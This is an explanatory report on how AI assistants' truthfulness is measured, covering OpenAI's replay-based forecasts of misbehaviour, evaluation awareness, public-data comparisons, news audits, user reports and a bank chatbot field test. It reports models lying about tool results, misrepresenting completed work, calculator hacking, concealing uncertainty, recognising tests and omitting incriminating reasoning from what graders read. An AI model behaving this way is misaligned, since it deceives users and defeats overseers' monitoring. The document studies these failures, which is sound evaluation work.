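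An improvement in average accuracy can hide both kinds of mistake. In an invented example, a doctor gets 70 of 100 decisions right alone, then sees a model's answers, 86 of which are right. The doctor corrects 15 mistakes because of the model but also changes five right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, but five of the final errors would not have happened without the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports this combination in its title. Its 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions, and the invitation did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. A warning would probably have made them check more carefully than they do at work.

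The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied people using language models for help with complicated software. Participants tended to follow the suggestions blindly, even when inaccurate, and did not understand how their wording affected the answers. The models are now old, but the result is still worrying because software is one of the easier places to catch a false answer. Users can see when a menu the assistant describes isn't there, but someone given a wrong historical date gets no such signal.

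The design used in *ChatBench* (2025) could measure this for ordinary factual questions. The study took 396 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and collected answers from two models alone, from people alone, and from people working with a model in 7,336 conversations. Comparing the three sets of answers can show how much the model adds to what people already know and how much of the model's knowledge reaches them.

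To measure truthfulness, testers would also need to count how many of the assistant's false answers people believed. Suppose assistant A gives a false answer to 4 percent of questions and users believe 90 percent of those answers, while B gives a false answer to 6 percent and users believe half of them, because B shows its sources and says when it is unsure. A misleads its users on 3.6 percent of questions and B on 3.0 percent, but a benchmark that counted only false answers would rank A higher.

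## Predicting behaviour before release by replaying real conversations

Before a company releases a new model, it has no real conversations with that model to sample. OpenAI instead takes conversations that people had with the previous model and has the new model write the next reply, a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all at OpenAI, used this method to forecast how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They then compared the forecasts with what the models did after release.

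### How the replay works

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to compare three train routes, gets a reply, and then asks which is cheapest in May. The researchers pick user messages like this second one at random from recent conversations. They delete everything after the chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply in conditions as close to ChatGPT's as the researchers can arrange.

An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The researchers add any that matter to their list, write grading instructions for each category and freeze them. A grader (GPT-5 with reasoning at high effort) labels every reply, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast rate for that category. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether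 each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close each forecast was to the real rate.

The last step is unusual. Later events can prove a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies wrong, but they can't do the same to a benchmark score because it doesn't include a testable prediction about use.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier versions. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

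On PRECIS-2, random sampling from real use would score 5 for recruitment. It would score perhaps 4 for eligibility, because the sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who withhold their data.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the replay could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with the difficult prompts that OpenAI reports in its system cards, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, the replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts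 in 16.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. When extremism is excluded, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much less decisive result. The replay's evidence on extremism was also weak, because its estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 replies and so depended on a handful of replies at most.

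The replay also predicts how often each behaviour will occur. Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

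The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat this assumption of no change. They scored each forecast *r* against the share *q* of replies that the grader flagged after release:

−[*q* log *r* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*)]

The score is lowest when *r* equals *q* and rises as the outcome becomes more surprising given the forecast. The replay scored better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and with a one-sided p-value of 0.66, the result does not support the hypothesis. A few categories dominate the average. The table shows five categories that involve misleading the user, in cases per 100,000 replies.

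| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted very accurately that lying about tools would triple. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled out the gain from that prediction, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

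Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its prediction was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is weaker support than it seems, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be. The replay is still useful as a warning, because it can predict an increase and assuming no change cannot. OpenAI could have learned from a replay, before releasing GPT-5.4, that the model would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

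The team registered these forecasts on 20 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They had registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, but then improved the software and made new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit.

The researchers later found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the replay. One made the forecasts from difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. After the corrections, the replay outperformed difficult prompts in six of nine categories instead of eight, and the researchers no longer treat that comparison as confirmation of their hypothesis.

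### The forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast from replayed conversations was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay of ChatGPT would give the same rates as actual use, so any difference must come from the replay's software and tools. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of starting from an older model's conversations.

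The software and tools caused most of the largest errors, just as the surrounding software changed the result on ARC-AGI-3. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference between the program that generated the replayed answers and the one ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed it.

Tools are hard to reproduce even with the right software, because a reply may depend on files, accounts or web pages that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past results from similar tool calls and read-only versions of online services.

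The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A replay of factual questions would face a similar problem with web search, since a page that misled the old model may have disappeared or been corrected.

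### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

Neither of the two categories that sound like measures of truthfulness shows how often ChatGPT gets facts wrong. The grader counts a claim as fabricated if the model presents it as true after indicating in its private reasoning that it is false. It counts uncertainty as concealed if the model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete.

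Both categories are closer to dishonesty than to error. Suppose a user asks when the author of *The Leopard* was born. If a model is confident that the answer is 1886 and gives that date, the answer is false but fits neither category. If its reasoning alternates between 1896 and 1898 and it then answers 1896 without any sign of doubt, it has concealed its uncertainty, even though the answer is right.

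The rates are correspondingly low. In the replay, GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.27 percent of replies, whereas OpenAI reported incorrect information in up to 5.8 percent of the model's responses with browsing. The second rate is about 20 times the first, but this is only a rough comparison because the two come from different sets of conversations. The replay rate is also a share of all replies, including those that rewrite a letter or return a greeting and contain few facts to get wrong.

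The most recent published forecasts for ChatGPT conversations in these categories are in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, reply to the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations, then compared the replies. It predicted that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10 percent less and misrepresent completed work about 30 percent less. It also predicted some increases, apparently including one in fabricated facts. OpenAI did not consider these increases very risky, because the rate was very low and the grader for that category is known to produce more false alarms than the others.

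A 10 percent change is small for this method. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 in its own conversations, the rates for misaligned behaviour differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI compared two replays because doing so removes this error if it affects both models equally. But OpenAI also counted a change as significant if chance would produce it up to 10 percent of the time, with no correction for testing several categories. With nine categories, about one would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

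No one can yet say how well the method has worked since GPT-5.4. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the outcomes. It says it will prioritize such checks in future system cards.

Both categories also depend on the model writing down its doubts. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A later model that appears to conceal less uncertainty may have become more honest, or it may have stopped mentioning its uncertainty where the grader can read it.

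The replay could estimate how often a model makes factual errors if the grader checked each claim against sources. The sampling and the new replies would stay the same, but checking claims would take far more work than looking for a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. This is similar to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being watched. For example, patients in a medical trial may take their pills more regularly.

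Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using replies by GPT-5.2. First, they gave each complete record to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the record came from ordinary use or a test. Second, they had a monitor read the reasoning behind each reply for signs of metagaming, which means thinking about how one will be graded or monitored. Third, they looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test.

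| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help. The replay has few such clues because real users wrote the messages.

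The first row shows what a model can detect when asked, not what it thinks about while answering. On the mathematics competition AIME, the detector recognised nearly every record as a test, but only 1.46 percent of the reasoning involved metagaming. The highest metagaming rates came from tests of scheming and cheating. None of the traditional tests was a general benchmark of factual accuracy, so the study doesn't show how much evaluation awareness distorts a score on something like SimpleQA. The distortion could go in either direction. A model that suspects a test may check its answer more carefully, or it may guess more readily because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

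Newer models recognise replays more often. For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, using a model to simulate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the increase may be partly because these two models are more prone to evaluation awareness and partly because the replays are less realistic. Both models were given the same tasks, so the difference between their rates must come mostly from the models.

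OpenAI considers a side-by-side comparison more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the real and replayed versions of a task, picked the replay as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, not far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Astra may detect differences that Sol does not.

Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions as Sol in this replay (34 against 73). The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement. Milder problems, including deception and concealed uncertainty, also became less common. These results come from use by programmers at one company, and the card gives no matching forecast for Astra's conversations with ChatGPT users.

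Awareness of being tested was much more common in purpose-written tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a very high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence that the model was or wasn't aligned.

### WildChat, a substitute for outsiders

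Only OpenAI can run these replays or check the forecasts, because nobody else has the conversations. The researchers therefore tried the public collection WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The rates of behaviours in these replies differed from those in actual use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

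These averages are too optimistic for an outsider interested in truthfulness. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, which covers a slightly larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that predictions from WildChat were worst in six categories they associate with agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. The six include the four closest to truthfulness, which are fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report errors in the six categories about 37 times those in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average factor of 3.6 for all misalignment categories, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

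Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, because it is hard to tell from a confident answer alone that the reasoning contained doubts.

WildChat is also old, and its conversations are short. About two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only says hello. Because the data came from people using OpenAI's models, it may predict those models' behaviour better than that of others. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to check public data against their own private records, which would show whether this is true.

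Public data does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat messages and used GPT-5.4 to check them for misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way.

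This agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists largely of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also appears in more serious situations, or that Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults such as hallucination, but they can't tell which. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models as a judge. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

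### What a replay can miss

An accurate forecast shows that the grader flags about as many replies after release as before, but not that its flags are correct. Suppose the grader catches every fabricated fact but also wrongly flags 2 in every 1,000 sound replies. Of the 322 replies per 100,000 that it flagged for GPT-5.4, about 200 would then be false alarms, and the true rate would be about 122. The same false alarms would appear in both the replay and the check after release, so the two rates could match closely even though both were far too high.

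A replay can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues put the detection limit at about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least 10, the number at which they assume their audit notices a new type. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new types. The assumption is weakly supported, because they could test it on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in a replay of GPT-5.1 but which was fairly common. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Zhao recommends for tests in general. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior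 before release by simulating deployment* (2026), presents the replay as an addition to targeted tests, not a replacement.

The method also generates only one new reply at a time, after earlier replies that the old model wrote. Replaying a later message therefore won't show a mistake that the new model would have made in its first answer and then relied on. The replay also doesn't show how the user would respond to the new reply, or whether the model would abandon a correct answer under pressure. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve forecasts for the tracked categories, but those experiments did not cover factual accuracy.

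Finally, people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than it did from one model to the next, though the opposite was true for the most variable categories. OpenAI also changed the hidden instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. Even recent conversations can't include requests that people will make only once the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

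## Checking answers after release: audits, user reports and field tests

OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what happened after release because it can read people's conversations with its models. Others have less evidence of how truthful a released assistant is. Fact-checkers and journalists ask the public product questions, users report mistakes they notice, and some organisations have experts review their own assistant's answers.

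For an assistant, follow-up in the PRECIS-2 sense can mean tracking what happens after an answer, such as whether the user discovers a mistake in the answer or acts on it. It can also mean tracking how the product performs as its model, its search results and the world change. A benchmark that a developer runs once before release provides neither kind of follow-up. Audits, user reports and field tests mostly provide evidence about the product, and they differ in what they can estimate.

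| | Outside audit | User reports | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The auditors | Users | Users, or people invited to try the product |
| Which answers someone checks | Nearly all of them | Those that a user thinks are wrong | All of them, or a sample |
| What it can estimate | Error rates on the chosen questions, and differences between products | No rate, but it can uncover new kinds of error | The error rate of one product for its own users |
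| What it cannot estimate | The error rate in ordinary use | How many errors users missed | Error rates of other products or later versions |

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading AI models the same questions every day for its new Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. Staff graded the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

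Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim on the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, and several described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as UK-wide. In a handful of cases, a model clearly failed on consistency, which Full Fact defines as giving materially the same answer over time and in different wordings. One model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

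An audit on a single day would probably miss intermittent faults. If a model gets a question wrong on one day in seven, at random, a single test has an 86 percent chance of missing the fault, while 70 daily tests are almost certain to find it.

Asking the same questions repeatedly does not make up for having only 22 of them. In ten weeks, one model would answer each question 70 times, giving 1,540 answers. If it always got the same two questions wrong and the rest right, its error rate would be 9.1 percent. A tester who treated the answers as independent would report a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 11 percent. Treating the 22 questions as the sample gives an interval of about 3 to 28 percent, which still assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a larger set.

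An answer may also change from one day to the next because the model's output varies by chance, a search found a different page, or the company updated the product. Asking each question several times a day would help to separate these causes. If the answers vary as much within a day as between days, chance is enough to explain the changes between days.

Full Fact published its questions and reference answers, so anyone can check its grading. But companies can now correct those 22 answers without improving any others, and an assistant that searches the web may find the reference answers. Publishing a correction does not always stop models from giving misinformation, however. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about the material.

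### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised an earlier and larger audit of answers about news with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from audiences, and journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers.

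They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. That figure counts poor sourcing, missing context and opinions presented as facts, as well as false statements. Significant sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim, affected 31 percent of answers, and significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent. Gemini had a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, but most of the difference came from sourcing. Each of the four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of its answers.

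Many of the factual mistakes were answers that had gone out of date. Benchmarks like SimpleQA don't test for this kind of error because they use only questions whose answers never change. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still Pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply.

This study tested free products with real audience questions, so it is closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks. But the broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The graders also worked for organisations that are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism. A second set of graders without that interest would have been a useful check.

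The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the results can be roughly compared over time. The share of answers to the BBC with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237. If the answers were independent, a drop that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 percent, which could well be chance. Both the questions and the products had changed between rounds, the questions because they followed the news. The BBC also used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second, so the comparison may understate how much the assistants improved.

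The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published another round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 percent figure. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, so the figure is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

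### Why audits reach different error rates

Auditors choose the questions, and their choice can change the result severalfold. Excluding sourcing problems, the broadcasters found significant issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The average over 30 such questions is not the error rate in ordinary use, even if audiences asked them all, because it depends on the mix of questions.

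Results varied even more in audits before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, lists error rates from 5.1 percent to almost 40 percent. The lowest is the rate across all voter questions in a study by a group called IFPG. The same study found 13.9 percent on the practical details of voting, which is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know where to vote.

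Forum AI, the source of the highest rate on that list, has also published a much higher figure. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from four chatbots, each judged by experts, and puts the chance of a flawed answer to a question about the midterms at 90 percent. That is not a rate of false answers, because an answer counts as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party or cites an outlet controlled by a foreign state.

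Two audits of false claims, published within days of each other in August 2026, left opposite impressions. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that the models in its trial made dozens of major errors. In the other audit, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

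*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Both audits can be right, because they used different claims and judged the chatbots by different standards. NPR's test has the advantage of comparing a chatbot's answer with what the same person would probably have found without it, which a count of errors does not do.

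The BBC acknowledged in its first study that the scale of errors in actual use was unknown and that different users may get different answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*.

### What user reports leave out

Users ask their own questions, so their reports do not depend on an auditor's choices. But a mistake leads to a report only if the user notices it and takes the trouble to report it:

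genuine reports = answers × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The company knows how many answers its assistant gave and how many reports it received. It usually doesn't know either of the last two shares, so it can't work out the error rate.

The shares of mistakes that users notice and report also differ between subjects, which can make a smaller problem look like the bigger one. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers about users' home towns and 3,000 about medicines. Users notice half of the mistakes about their towns but only 5 percent of those about medicines, and they report a tenth of what they notice. The company then receives 50 reports about towns and 15 about medicines.

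Trends in user reports can also mislead. If an update halves the number of errors while a more prominent report button doubles the share that users report, the number of reports stays the same. If an update makes mistakes more plausible, reports may fall even though users believe more false answers.

Users probably miss many errors. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) says only one in four ChatGPT users report clicking on links, and some of those who click will not check the claim. The EBU cites research in which just 24 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, which covers research by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, notes that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they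 overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgement above their own.

People who notice errors often don't report them, as apparently happened with the Nigerian health workers. Users also sometimes mistake a correct answer for a false one and report it, so a company has to check reports before counting them.

User reports are most valuable for finding faults that nobody thought to test for. One confirmed report proves that an error can occur in ordinary use. If the company has kept the conversation, developers can try to reproduce the error and fix it. OpenAI uses reports this way in its test sets of flagged conversations. A sudden rise in reports after an update is a good reason to investigate, even though it doesn't show how much the error rate rose.

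### A field test at a Korean financial service

To estimate an error rate, someone has to check answers whether or not a user complained. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal field test of a financial chatbot used in Korea. The chatbot answers from passages it finds in a collection of documents. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as errors of some kind. Some of these drew on outdated documents, needed trimming or responded badly to attempts to manipulate the chatbot. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations.

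The confirmed share is 224/434, or 51.6 percent. Applying it to all the flagged answers gives the estimate:

960 × (224/434) ≈ 495 hallucinations

495/2,265 ≈ 21.9%

If the 434 were a random sample of the flagged answers, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 20 to 24 percent. If the experts instead started with the answers that looked most like hallucinations, the estimate is too high. For example, if hallucinations were half as common among the other 526 flagged answers, the rate would be 15.9 percent. The rate could be as low as 9.9 percent, if none of the 526 was a hallucination, or as high as 33.1 percent, if all of them were.

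The calculation also assumes that none of the 1,305 answers the assessors left unflagged were hallucinations. If that is wrong, the estimate is too low. For example, if 5 percent of those answers were hallucinations, the overall rate would be 24.8 percent. Testers could check this by inspecting a random sample of 200 unflagged answers. If they found no hallucinations, the rate among unflagged answers would probably be below 1.5 percent, which would add less than one percentage point to the overall rate.

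Even a perfect count would not give the share of answers that were false, because Cho and colleagues define hallucination broadly.

| Type of hallucination | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or the earlier conversation | 45 |
| Adds claims or opinions that the documents do not support | 82 |
| Misses the point of the question | 21 |
| Refuses although the documents contain the answer | 11 |
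| Answers although the documents do not contain the answer | 65 |

A refusal contains no false claim about finance, and an unsupported claim may be true. Scaled up in the same way, the 45 contradictions correspond to 4.4 percent of all answers. Adding the two kinds of unsupported answer raises this to 18.8 percent. If the assumptions about uninspected answers hold, the share of answers with a false statement is probably between these two figures.

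The field test also found a very different mix of errors from a controlled test in the same paper. In the controlled test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 404 questions from the K-FinHallu benchmark, and another model classified 282 of the 808 answers as hallucinations. Two-thirds of those were refusals to answer when the documents contained the answer, compared with 5 percent in the field. Nearly all of these refusals came from GPT-4o. The chatbot in the field test may have used a different model and different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of real use. Still, a team that used the controlled test to decide what to fix might have worked mainly on an error that was rare in the field.

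The 21.9 percent figure applies to one chatbot during one test. Cho and colleagues warn that the mix of errors may shift with the service's settings. The attempts to manipulate the chatbot suggest that some people were trying to break it, and their questions may have been harder than those of ordinary customers.

### What drug regulators can see

Medicine has a similar problem with new drugs, because trials before approval are too small to find rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after they approve a drug.

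One source is reports of suspected side effects, which British doctors and patients send through the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, and manufacturers must also pass on serious cases they learn about. The reports have much the same weaknesses as user reports about assistants. Patients and doctors miss side effects or don't report them, and the number of reports does not show how many people took the drug. Regulators therefore investigate unusual clusters of reports but don't use them to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

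Drug regulators can then check records that exist whether or not anyone suspected a problem. The US regulator's Sentinel system, for example, uses data from insurers and health care organisations to compare people who took a drug with similar people who did not. The records include patients who never reported anything and show how many people received the drug.

For assistants, the closest equivalent is the company's store of conversations. Compared with medical records, it has the advantage of containing the answer itself, which an expert can check directly, but the disadvantage of rarely showing what the user did next. The main obstacle for outsiders is access, because normally only the company has all the data they would need. To estimate how often an assistant misinforms its users, they would need a random sample of conversations, the total number from which it was drawn, and the model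 version and settings behind each answer. To interpret user reports, they would also need to know which of those conversations users had flagged.

The chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is a wide consensus that outside auditors should be able to examine AI companies' systems, according to Full Fact. Full Fact's own daily test works without such access. The EBU wants developers to publish their results regularly for each language and market. These results would help, but outsiders could not check them without seeing the answers. The Korean field test has this problem because its raw cases come from proprietary user interactions, so Cho and colleagues could release only totals. An independent auditor working inside a company could draw the sample and recheck the grading without making users' conversations public.

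## Designing a more pragmatic test of truthfulness, and what it costs

Suppose a public library wants an AI assistant to answer visitors' questions on its website and its public computers. Two suppliers have made offers, and the library must choose assistant A, assistant B or neither for the next year. A real library could follow the steps described here.

Librarians argued about unrepresentative tests long before chatbots. In the 1980s, researchers tested reference desks by having people pose as visitors and ask questions with known answers. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, a review of Hernon and McClure's work, explains that they concluded from such studies that librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of factual and bibliographic questions. Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*,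 objected that anyone measuring a reference desk must ask how well the test represents the main body of questions the desk receives. The same objection applies to most benchmarks, and it is a good reason for the library to test its own staff rather than borrow the 55 percent figure.

### Visitors, questions and the comparison

The library invites everyone who opens its help page during randomly chosen hours to take part, whether they are in the building or at home. Visitors who consent ask whatever they came to ask, in their own words and language, with as many follow-up questions as they like. The library excludes only questions it would not pass to any assistant. It also counts the people who refuse, and staff note the broad subject of questions that visitors bring to the desk instead.

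A test that uses real questions also needs enough of them. *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* describes a test of four older chatbots on 28 questions from users of Rider University's library. An assistant that answered 25 of the 28 correctly could have a true accuracy between about 73 and 96 percent, so a test of this size can't tell apart assistants with similar accuracy.

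A computer randomly assigns each consenting visitor to A, to B or to the help the library already offers, which depends on the hour. *Library LedAI* (2025) reports that San José State University's library launched its chatbot, KingbotGPT, in 2024 for times when live reference help is unavailable. At those times the fair comparison is with a search engine, because no librarian is on duty. During staffed hours it is with a librarian and a search engine together.

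Both suppliers deliver the product that any other library would get, with web search on and every other setting at its default. They are not allowed to send engineers to tune it during the trial. For each answer, the library records the date and, if the supplier discloses it, the model version.

### What counts as a failure

The primary outcome is whether the visitor leaves with a materially false belief. At the end of the visit, the visitor writes a sentence saying what they think the answer is, or ticks "I still don't know". A false belief is material if it concerns the main thing the visitor asked or would probably change what they do. For example, a visitor who asks about the deadline for a school application and leaves with the wrong date has a materially false belief, but one who learns the right deadline and a slightly wrong date for the school's founding does not.

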